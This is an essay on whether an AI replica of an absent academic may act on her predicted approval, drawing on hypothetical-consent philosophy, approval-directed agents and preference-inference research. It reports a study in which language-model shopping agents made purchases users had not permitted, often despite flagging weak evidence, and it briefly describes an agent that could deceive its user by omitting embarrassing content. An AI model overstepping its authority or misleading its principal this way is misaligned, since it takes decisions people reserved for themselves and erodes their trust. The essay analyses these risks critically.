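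Within about a week, OpenAI let people add restrictions in their own words. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, suggested that they could, for example, keep their likeness out of political commentary or stop it from saying a particular word. Software can apply the second rule by searching a script for the word, but the first depends on context. A video of Ines drinking lemonade might count as political commentary in a week when her country is arguing about a sugar tax. People had made videos before the restrictions were available, and a new rule can't remove the copies that viewers have downloaded. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down.

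On many platforms the company writes the rules. Binker Cosen describes how automated checks on prompts and outputs let through some prohibited uses and block some legitimate ones, and how users get round them by rephrasing a request, splitting it into stages or combining several tools. Some platforms let people appeal to a human reviewer, but others offer almost no way to contest a mistake. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, restricts what an avatar can say about subjects such as legal advice, news and religious practices, partly according to the customer's subscription plan. The limits can therefore change when a customer pays more, even if the wishes of the person depicted have not changed.

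### Four ways of writing a limit

Suppose Ines can leave her replica one rule before she travels, and the replica follows it. She could list permitted uses ("Answer questions from staff and reporters about my published work") or forbidden topics ("Don't discuss new research or my colleagues"). She could instead ask to approve each item before it goes out, or set a general standard ("Do nothing I would find embarrassing"). The table applies each rule to the four requests.

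| Rule | A: her view of the tax | B: yesterday's study | C: the public letter | D: the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Allowed, but the replica guesses what she would say now | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Forbidden topics | Allowed, with the same guess | Not allowed | Not mentioned, so it guesses | Not mentioned, so it guesses |
| Approval of each item | Waits for her | Waits for her | Waits for her | Waits for her |
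| General standard | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses |

The replica can refuse three of the requests without estimating what Ines would think, because anything not on the list of permitted uses is prohibited. But it also turns down things she would have welcomed. The partner university gets no decision about its deadline for two weeks, even if she has granted a dozen such extensions before. The list's limits are also unclear in places. A reporter who can't get a comment on the study can ask whether it changes anything in Ines's article, which is a question about her published work. She has permitted an answer about the tax itself, but the replica still has to guess whether she holds the same view and which of her conditions she would insist on.

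Unlike a list of permitted uses, a list of forbidden topics allows whatever it omits, which is a bad default for a replica that can act. Signing a letter and moving a deadline are acts rather than topics, so the list doesn't cover them, and the replica has only its estimate of the absent person's approval to go on. A list of forbidden topics is useful for adding exceptions to a list of permitted uses, but it is dangerous as a replacement.

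If Ines approves the final wording of each item, nobody has to guess what she would approve. But this removes most of the reason to have a replica, and both reporters will have published before she gets back. It suits the letter best, because campaigns often collect signatures over weeks and the decision to sign would be her own.

Under the general standard, the replica has to guess every time what would embarrass Ines, and embarrassment is sometimes the wrong test. A three-week extension would embarrass nobody, but it would commit her institute to something she hasn't agreed to. The standard is useful for catching cases that no list foresees. Few contracts would mention a villain who repeats a player's swear words in order to disapprove of them, but Jones's family wouldn't have needed a clause to recognise the problem. The standard therefore works well as a veto, which lets the replica withhold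 an answer that the list allows but never give one that the list doesn't. If the replica then guesses wrong about what embarrasses Ines, the result is usually a missing answer rather than an unauthorised one.

Ines could combine all four. The replica may tell staff and reporters what she has argued in her published work, giving the date. It may not assess other people's research. It may not sign anything or change a commitment unless she has approved that item, and it should hold back any answer likely to embarrass her. The first rule would probably count as a reasonably specific description under AB 2602 if she gave the replica her voice. Under these rules, the second reporter hears that she is travelling, and the campaign and the partner university wait. The first reporter gets her published argument with its date, so the replica no longer has to guess whether she has changed her mind.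 It still has to choose which of her conditions to fit into two sentences. She could remove that choice by making it quote the article word for word, but the reporter could quote the article without a replica.

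## Why predicted approval is not the same as permission

Ines's rules make the partner university wait two weeks for an answer that her replica could probably give now. She has granted a dozen such extensions before. Suppose the press office tests the replica on her old email, and it predicts her replies to requests like this one correctly 98 times out of 100. Waiting for her then looks like a formality, and there is a tempting argument for skipping it:

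1. Consent matters because it makes what others do in Ines's name depend on her will.
2. An accurate prediction of her answer also depends on her will, since it would come out differently if she wanted something else.
3. So an accurate prediction does what her consent would do, and permits the act.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) write that one way to respect the autonomy of patients who can no longer decide for themselves is to "get the right answer", although they acknowledge critics who think the means matter too. Surrogates in many countries must already choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this rule into a question of fact (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that one ought to act on the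 answer). Better prediction helps only with the question of fact.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "depend on her will", which could mean either that what happens matches what Ines wants or that it happens because she decided it. Acting on a prediction can give Ines what she wants, but it doesn't mean she decided it.

### Agreements that nobody made

The best-known attack on hypothetical agreement comes from political philosophy. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice partly by arguing that people would choose them if they temporarily didn't know their own talents and tastes. Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

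Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Perhaps he would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game, but Dworkin thinks this doesn't commit the winning player to anything. Telling him "you would have agreed" is only a vivid way of claiming that abandoning the hand is fair, and that claim needs its own argument. If "Ines would have agreed" just means that three more weeks is a reasonable thing to ask for, then the partner university has a good case to put to her but doesn't yet have an extension.

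It also matters why someone would have agreed. Dworkin's player might have accepted an unattractive rule only because he badly wanted to play. He can admit this and still think he was lucky that nobody insisted on the rule. Ines may have granted half of her dozen extensions because the partner's director phoned her and she hates arguing on the phone. A replica that learned from the emails she wrote afterwards will correctly predict another yes. But she may be glad that the director can't reach her for two weeks, in which case the prediction is a poor reason to say yes for her.

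Predicted approval can also be out of date. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. Dworkin points out that a court can't fairly make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed to on Monday. The replica can make the same mistake if its archive ends on the day Ines left. If her funder moves its deadline forward while she is travelling, the replica may predict the answer she would have given before she heard about the change.

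But Dworkin thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes help to justify an act, as when a doctor gives a transfusion to a man found unconscious and bleeding, with every reason to think he would agree to it. The man was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". The replica's defenders could argue similarly, because an up-to-date prediction would also be about what Ines wants now.

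### What hypothetical consent can do

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to work out when hypothetical consent matters. He starts with two objections, including Dworkin's argument that giving consent is exercising a power, and a power that nobody exercises has no effect, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

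The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. The unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, and her wish to live already justifies it. Enoch replies that she could have agreed for any number of reasons, such as fear of death, duty to her family or a philosophy paper she wants to finish, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. She would agree in all these cases, so her hypothetical consent can be what makes the treatment permissible. The reply works less well for what someone would accept "if they were rational", because that condition already includes a judgment about which reasons are good.

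To answer Dworkin's objection, Enoch asks what actual consent is for. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because he is terrified of needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in the example, forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first patient, but he is much less sure about the second. The first patient may see his fear as something to overcome, but the second patient's faith is central to who she is, so a doctor who overrides it attacks her self. The value at stake is what Enoch calls *nonalienation*, the ability to live by one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value because asking what people would agree to without their passing fears helps to identify those commitments.

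His second value is *sovereignty*, which concerns who has the last say. Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but it is his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists. What he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Hypothetical consent therefore can't replace actual consent where sovereignty is at stake. Enoch makes the same point about politics, where a dictator is still a dictator even if his policies match everyone's deep commitments.

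Whether prediction looks useful depends heavily on what people mean by autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), which surveyed German doctors, suggests that predicting patients' preferences will seem futile to doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty and helpful to those who think of it as authenticity. It adds that the first group should find human surrogates just as futile.

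In Enoch's view, sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious, because the patient can't decide anything. Ines is as capable of deciding on a plane as in her office, and she only lacks the email. The decision is still hers, even if her absence makes it inconvenient to leave it to her.

This is awkward for the argument from accuracy. The three-week extension is probably the easiest of the four requests to predict, but it is also the most like the salt. It hardly affects Ines's deep commitments, so almost all of her interest in it is in making the decision herself, and no prediction, however accurate, can satisfy that interest.

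### Wronged despite a yes

Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague is away, and you want to borrow a book from his office. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you correctly predict that he would say yes, you would be wrong to conclude that he approves of your taking the book.

The same could happen with the campaign's letter. Suppose Ines comes home to find her name on it, agrees with every sentence, and would have signed if the campaign had reached her. She might still have asked for a change to the third paragraph, or made the campaign wait until her board had met. She has also lost the chance to give her support herself, because it was given for her. Dworkin's remark that the person loses nothing fits a man who is bleeding to death, but not Ines, because the campaign could have asked her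 and waited.

Defenders of prediction can improve their argument by having the replica predict whether Ines would mind if it went ahead without asking, rather than whether she would say yes. It would then leave the colleague's book on the shelf. This may be enough for small matters. Enoch credits Tom Dougherty with the example of gently touching sleeping passengers to wake them at the last stop, which seems fine because they would surely have agreed. But nobody can ask them first without waking them, the touch is trivial, and hardly anyone wants to end up in the depot. None of this is true of a signature. If the replica correctly predicts that Ines won't mind, the office can expect no complaint from her, but she still hasn't given the replica the power to sign.

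### Which approval?

"Ines would approve" also doesn't specify when she would approve, how much she would know or which of her wishes count. These details matter for the second reporter's request. Ines likes to see the data before she judges a study, but suppose that when a study contradicts her own work, she often sends a quick dismissal and regrets it the next day. Suppose also that yesterday's study contains a coding error that anyone would find after two days with the data, and that the replica has already found it. The replica has drafted three replies: a dismissal ("Another weak study"), a specific criticism of the coding, and a holding reply that says she is travelling and hasn't read the paper.

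| Version of approval | Draft she would approve |
|---|---|
| Before publication, as she is, with only the press release | The dismissal |
| Before publication, with full information | The specific criticism |
| Before publication, as the careful reader she wishes to be | The holding reply |
| A week after publication | Whichever one turned out well |

The last row is unstable because it depends on luck. If other researchers confirm the error, Ines may be delighted with the criticism. If the reporter garbles it, she may disown the same words. Enoch also doubts that later approval can settle the matter. Even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy about her transfusion, he thinks it would still differ morally from treating the patient who fears needles. (In law, approval after the act can make it count as authorised, which is called ratification, but the person has to actually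 give it. A prediction that Ines will ratify a comment isn't ratification.)

A test on old email measures the first row, since it compares predictions with the replies Ines actually sent, including the ones she regretted. A replica that scores 98% could therefore send the dismissal every time. Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent needs something closer to the third row, excluding impulses she would disown. The argument from accuracy therefore uses evidence about one kind of approval to justify acting on another.

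A person's predicted answer can conflict with his commitments, and it isn't always clear which should decide. Enoch describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as devoted as any other but who, if awake and facing death, would give in and ask for the transfusion. An accurate prediction would be that he'd say yes, even though his commitments require him to refuse. Enoch admits that he doesn't know what the doctor should do if this patient arrives unconscious.

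### Agents that act on predicted approval

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed predicted approval as a way to build AI systems in general. His *Approval directed agents* describes an AI agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so he can oversee many such agents while he is away.

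Christiano proposed agents that choose the actions their user would rate most highly, as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its user. If an agent instead works from a careless version of its user's ratings, it will probably just do mediocre work, and the user will notice.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions that aren't the best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise a disastrous crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If Hugh rated stopping at a sound bridge 0.995, for example, Arthur would stop. Similarly, the 98% prediction about Ines gives the chance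 that she would say yes, but not how much she would mind in the other 2% of cases.

Christiano is also fairly explicit that he means approval after reflection. Arthur might predict what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought, perhaps with hindsight, assistants and powerful computers. Another post, *Abstract approval-direction*, refers to what the operator would think "upon reflection". Christiano worries that very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities, so he prefers something like a few hours at Hugh's desk under normal conditions. This is close to the full-information row of the table, and it suits an assistant, because Hugh benefits if Arthur's choices are better than his own. But an approval-directed replica might publish the criticism of the coding in Ines's name, and readers would credit her with a judgment she never made.

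The proposal does help with manipulation. Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, takes a comparison from Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise the approval it will receive can raise its score by deceiving the person. An approval-directed agent judges each plan by the person's current standards, and people generally disapprove of plans to brainwash them. If a replica's score depended on how pleased Ines was with its weekly summary, it could do well by leaving out an embarrassing comment. That plan would score badly if the replica instead predicted what she would say today about leaving things out.

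Byrnes also considers the risk that the prediction is wrong. No human can check every plan an AI considers, so the AI has to use a learned substitute for the human, which may differ from the real person. The problem is worse for a replica if the same model both drafts a comment and predicts whether Ines would approve of it, because its mistakes about her are then likely to get through its own check.

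Christiano does suggest that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. His reason is reliability rather than respect for Hugh's sovereignty, since this ensures that Arthur will also ask when he is wrongly confident. If Arthur never made mistakes, that reason would disappear, but Ines could still complain about the letter.

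An approval-directed replica could take Ines's complaint into account, because "ask Ines" can be one of the actions it rates. If she strongly prefers to sign things herself, asking will get the highest rating. But a high rating doesn't authorise an action. Permission is hardly an issue between Hugh and Arthur, because Hugh has set Arthur up to act for him, but it is an issue when the press office wants to know whether it may commit Ines to a deadline.

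### What people would let an agent buy

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, measured the difference between what people would like and what they would let software do, using online shopping. Their example is an agent that knows a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds her a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. They treat two questions about it as separate functions:

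- *Fit*, φ(p, u), is a number from 0 to 1 for how well product p suits user u.
- *Authority*, π(p, e, u), is the furthest step the agent may appropriately take without asking, given the evidence e about this particular purchase.

Authority (π) depends on whether the product information settles the shopper's known concern, whether she can return the item, how the price compares with her limit, and whether the decision is really urgent. Fit (φ) may help predict it, but high fit doesn't guarantee high authority.

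To test this, the researchers took recurring concerns from real clothing and hotel reviews and wrote purchase scenarios around them. They started each scenario with every factor favourable, then changed one factor at a time, or occasionally more. Ten clothing scenarios and five hotel scenarios, each in 18 versions, made 270 cases. Fifteen annotators played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One annotator labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each. Sixteen language models then decided on the same kinds of purchase.

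In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal, and she could return it. Even so, people withheld permission for automatic purchase in 37 of the 63 labels, choosing "confirm first" in 33 and "don't buy" in four. When the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still allowed the agent to buy it in 29% of labels. A good match was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for permission to buy.

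The models were much more likely to buy. When told to buy the best match and not to bother checking, they bought in 97% of the most favourable cases. They bought in 89% of the poor-match cases in the main analysis. In 60% of the purchases they made despite weak product evidence, they had themselves marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. They hardly ever chose to ask. But they respected an explicit limit, buying only 0.4% of the time when the price was 20% above the shopper's stated ceiling.

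Some of this overreach may be less serious than it looks. The human labels stayed the same whichever instruction the model received, but a shopper who says "don't bother checking with me" has arguably given some permission.

#### Learning where a person draws the line

The annotators disagreed considerably, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But Shimizu and colleagues found patterns in each person's answers. They trained a simple statistical model on one annotator's labels to predict where that annotator would allow automatic purchase in other cases. After 30 to 40 labels, the median score was 0.79, and individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

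That is useful but well below the 98% that made waiting for Ines seem like a formality. In a related comparison, always guessing an annotator's more common answer was right 68% of the time. The best single combination of model and instruction reached 72%, and a boundary learned mainly from the annotator's own labels reached 82%.

The learned boundaries also didn't transfer between clothes and hotels. A model trained on one and tested on the other scored 0.31 to 0.32 at predicting which of the three answers the annotator gave, about the same as random guessing. Within the same domain, the scores were 0.83 to 0.91. This test used only the one annotator who had labelled every case, so it is weak evidence about people in general, but it is a reason not to use Ines's dozen extensions to predict which letters she would let the replica sign.

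Shimizu and colleagues then turned each annotator's boundary into a "policy card", a short list of rules such as "confirm first when nonreturnable", and added it to the agent's instructions. All sixteen models made fewer unauthorised purchases. In cases where the annotator hadn't allowed a purchase, Gemini-3.1-Pro's buying rate fell from 42% to 11%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 87% to 48%. But the share of permitted purchases that the agents failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers tested the cards on the same cases they had used to write them, so the results show how well models follow a card but don't show how well a card handles new cases.

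They also tried applying the same rule to everyone. A separate, cheaper model checked whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask before buying. This eliminated automatic purchases on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the agents asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if they had confirmed every purchase. Relying on the buying model's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of these purchases.

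#### From shopping to speaking

The annotators were role-playing a shopper described on a card and spent no money of their own, so their labels may not match what they would allow with their own bank account. They came from the researchers' professional and academic network, and two who were or later became members of the team supplied 30% of the labels. Without those two, annotators still withheld automatic purchase in 25 of the remaining 45 labels in the most favourable case.

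The labels also don't show why people wanted to confirm. Some may have thought that spending their money was their decision. Others may have suspected that the agent had missed something, and would have let a more reliable one go ahead. Only the first reason counts directly against the argument from accuracy. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives models separate answers for missing permission and missing information. Under this distinction, Ines's replica lacks information about yesterday's study and permission for the letter.

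Shopping is also simpler than speaking for someone. An agent buying shoes can look up the price and the returns policy. A comment to a reporter has neither, and it affects what other people believe about Ines. People seem unlikely to be more relaxed about statements in their name than about shoes, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Putting a prediction inside a permission

A learned boundary predicts what someone would allow instead of what they would like, but it is still a prediction, so on its own it has the same problem. Ines could make it part of a real permission. Before her trip, she could mark forty old requests from the partner university "agree", "ask me" or "decline", and the office could turn her answers into a policy card. If she read the card, corrected it and told the office to let the replica follow it, any extension the card covered would rest on something she had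 decided. The replica could still misjudge whether the card covered a new request.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) draws a similar distinction for patients, arguing that predicted preferences, however much personal data they draw on, differ in kind from preferences that patients have deliberately formed and authorised others to use. Suppose the office had instead worked out the card from Ines's sent mail and switched it on without showing her. Even if it matched word for word the card she would have approved, she would not have given the replica permission to move the deadline.

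## What past words and choices can show about a new case

Even with a policy card that Ines has approved, her replica must judge how a new request relates to the old ones. Nothing in her archive mentions the campaign's letter (request C), but the replica can still estimate whether she would sign it. It first uses her past decisions to judge which hypotheses about what she cares about are more probable, then estimates how likely she is to sign under each hypothesis.

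Predicted approval is the average of those predictions, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is:

P(yes | record) = Σ P(h | record) × P(yes | h)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h that the replica considers. To get P(h | record), the replica uses Bayes' rule: it multiplies how plausible h was to begin with by how probable the record would be if h were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The formula assumes that the record matters to the new letter only through the hypotheses.)

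### Ten letters and two answers

Suppose Ines has been asked to sign ten public letters. She signed the six about food policy, all from medical societies. She declined the other four, which were about subjects like housing and transport and all came from campaign groups. The new letter is about food policy but comes from a campaign group, a combination she has never faced.

She has signed all six letters on food policy but none of the four from campaign groups, so her record suggests yes if the replica sorts the letters by topic and no if it sorts them by organiser.

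These are the topic hypothesis and the organiser hypothesis. To allow for exceptions, suppose each gives a 90% chance that she signs a letter of the kind she favours and a 10% chance that she signs any other. Both then give her ten decisions the same probability (0.9¹⁰, or about 35%), so the record doesn't favour either. If the replica starts with equal confidence in both, predicted approval is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though her ten decisions were perfectly consistent.

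Now add an eleventh letter, from a medical society but about air pollution.

| Record | Topic hypothesis | Organiser hypothesis | Predicted approval of the new letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten letters | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten letters, and she signed the eleventh | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Ten letters, and she declined the eleventh | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The eleventh letter is informative because the hypotheses disagree about it. A hundred more food-policy letters from medical societies would have changed nothing.

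The answer also depends on which hypotheses the replica considers. A third hypothesis, that Ines signs only when a letter is about food policy *and* comes from a medical society, fits the ten letters equally well. If the replica initially gives all three hypotheses equal probability, predicted approval is 37% after ten letters. If Ines declined the eleventh, it is 48% rather than 82%.

### The reference-class problem

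Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek defines it in *The reference class problem is your problem too* as the way the probability of something can change depending on how one classifies it. He argues that people who define probabilities as degrees of belief have their own version of the problem, which is usually treated as a difficulty for those who define them as frequencies. Ines's replica has the problem too. The weighted average avoided a choice between topic and organiser only by starting at 50% for each, which nothing in her archive justified.

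Narrowing the class doesn't help much. The class of food-policy letters from campaign groups has only one member, the letter Ines hasn't answered. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that shrinking a class to one member defeats the purpose of having classes, because the class is no longer general. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* is more hopeful about systems that make many predictions at once, where statistical tools can reduce the problem, but it accepts that they can't solve it for an individual case. A replica company could check whether its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, both when grouped by topic and when grouped by organiser. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't determine which grouping fits Ines's letter.

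Software can also choose a class without anyone noticing. If a replica answers by looking up old emails on the same subject, it has already classed them by topic. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) criticises this kind of search because similarity of topic doesn't show whether an old message is evidence about the present question. It proposes retrieving a message only if doing so moves the model's prediction towards the correct answer. Under that rule, the refusals about housing and transport could be more useful for the sugar-tax letter than another article about sugar.

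A recorded reason would take less effort to get than an eleventh letter. If Ines had once replied "I don't sign for campaign groups", that would nearly rule out the topic hypothesis. Without reasons, one choice fits many explanations. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses this by prompting a language model for several distinct reasons why someone might pick one item over another. It also puts inferred preferences into plain language so that they can be edited. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that relevant reasons let models learn preferences from less data, but irrelevant ones made learning worse. A reply such as "I'm afraid I'm travelling" probably gives an irrelevant reason.

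The office could also ask her before she leaves. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes a method in which a language model generates possible questions and plausible answers, and the system calculates how much each answer would change its estimate of the user's preferences. By that measure, "Would you sign another medical society's letter about food?" is useless, and "Does it matter to you who organises a letter?" is very good.

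### Whether language models reason this way

Language models don't automatically do this averaging. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a game about flights to train models to do better. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

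In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that one of these models, the small Gemma 2 9B, agreed with an ideal Bayesian reasoner at close to the chance rate of one in three before training. After training on users' true choices, it agreed 69% of the time. Training on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong, raised this to 84%. The recommendations probably helped more because they always reflect the evidence so far, while a user's true choice can be unpredictable from that evidence.

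Larger models may need less help. But the game is also easier than Ines's case because its simulated users have fixed preferences and, except in some deliberately noisy tests, always choose the flight that fits them best. Ines sometimes does things that don't fit what she wants. The next section covers how well current replicas predict real people.

### Wanting something and making a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from how the person errs. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

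For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of what the person wants. So everything Ines has ever done is compatible with every reward function, including one on which she hates public health.

It is natural to reply that one should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some of the simplest ones are absurd:

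- Ines wants nothing, and behaves as she does anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces an explanation that is about as simple but has the opposite values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

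Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he had the better hand. These opposite motives produce the same call. Watching her in other games would help in practice, but they point out that interpreting those games already requires many assumptions about how people think.

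The proof is no obstacle to a replica that only has to predict the reply Ines would send, because it assumes the observer already knows what the person will do in every situation. It is a problem when the replica should leave out her mistakes, as most of the versions of approval in the previous section require. It also matters in practice when a request is new and the replica has to extrapolate from her past behaviour, because a value and a bad habit may lead to different replies.

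#### Watching and testing

Suppose a partner laboratory makes 80% of its deliveries on time, but Ines registers only half of the punctual ones. To her, the laboratory seems to be on time 40% of the time, and she will treat it as an unbiased person would treat a laboratory that really was on time 40% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result of this kind for a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. If the distortion is fixed, an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing whether the user is biased, however long the observer watches.

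Confirmation bias differs from a fixed bias because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the observer can test for it by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a confident and biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. This test wouldn't reveal Ines's fixed bias against the laboratory, since she would recognise a failure with or without it.

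Nobody should sabotage deliveries to study Ines, but the press office could show her the delivery log. If she says "I had no idea they were so reliable", her reluctance came from a mistaken belief. If she is still reluctant after seeing the log, she may have another reason.

#### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's mistakes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*.

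*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to miss it, but software that attributes the wrong bias to the student might infer that they enjoy writing late at night and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

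Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn the person's biases there. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that did the learning was an imprecise planner, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

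The most useful assumption for a replica still seems to be that it knows the person's goal. Economists also have to separate what people want from what they believe, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that beliefs are easier to recover when the goal can be treated as known, as with a serving player who is trying to win a game. Ines surely wants her grant applications to succeed. If she plans to finish each one a week early and always submits it an hour before the deadline, she probably underestimates how long writing takes. The replica can then suspect that she makes the same mistake when she promises delivery dates to partners. This assumes that she plans both kinds of work the same way, which may be false.

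### Habits that a person disowns

Suppose the archive holds forty of Ines's replies to studies that contradict her work, and she wrote twenty-five of them late at night in a rage. A replica that copies her most common response will write another angry reply.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" helps explain what is wrong with sending it. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say, in a passage Pomona College quotes, that what moves him is "a force other than his own".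 Frankfurt calls another addict a wanton because he has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins.

If Ines wishes she would act patiently, her late-night emails resemble the unwilling addict's drug-taking. Someone else could write the same twenty-five emails and be proud of them all. Counting the emails can't distinguish these two people, but what happened the next morning might. Ines may have apologised, or asked her assistant to hold anything she sends after eleven. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether people are satisfied with their motives. *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". An apology is some evidence of resistance, though Ines may only have been polite.

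Endorsement may also take more than one form. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories based on endorsement struggle to account for certain people, and distinguishes two forms that both contribute to autonomy. Ines could dislike her bluntness and still feel that a replica without it wasn't her.

The replica shouldn't discard Ines's angry emails, because they may reveal what she cares about. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a simulated person who can reach either of two rewards only by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the danger, so the observer learns which one she values more. Similarly, Ines's polite replies may all sound alike, while her angry emails may all concern studies whose researchers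 hid their funding. The replica could learn from those emails that she cares about disclosure without copying their tone.

For this, the office could show her several old replies and ask which she would want the replica to imitate, and why. Her answers wouldn't be final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

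### What real archives get wrong

The ten letters were an unusually good record because Ines answered every request. In a real archive, many of her decisions leave no trace.

If she drafts a comment, then decides not to make it and deletes the draft, the archive has no record of that decision and makes her look readier to comment than she is. Saving every deleted sentence would be intrusive, and she may have deleted some so that nobody would use them. A better solution is for her to choose a small set of refusals to include, such as ten interviews she turned down, with a line about why.

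**Different audiences.** Ines might tell a minister that the tax is promising and a colleague that the evidence is thin. Both statements can be honest, since the minister wants a recommendation and the colleague wants to know what could be wrong with it. But a replica that averages the two will produce a view she has never expressed, and one that gives a reporter the colleague's version could embarrass her in a newspaper. The archive should keep the recipient and occasion with each message. If she has never discussed a subject with a certain audience, she could write one answer for a reporter and one for a colleague to show how they differ.

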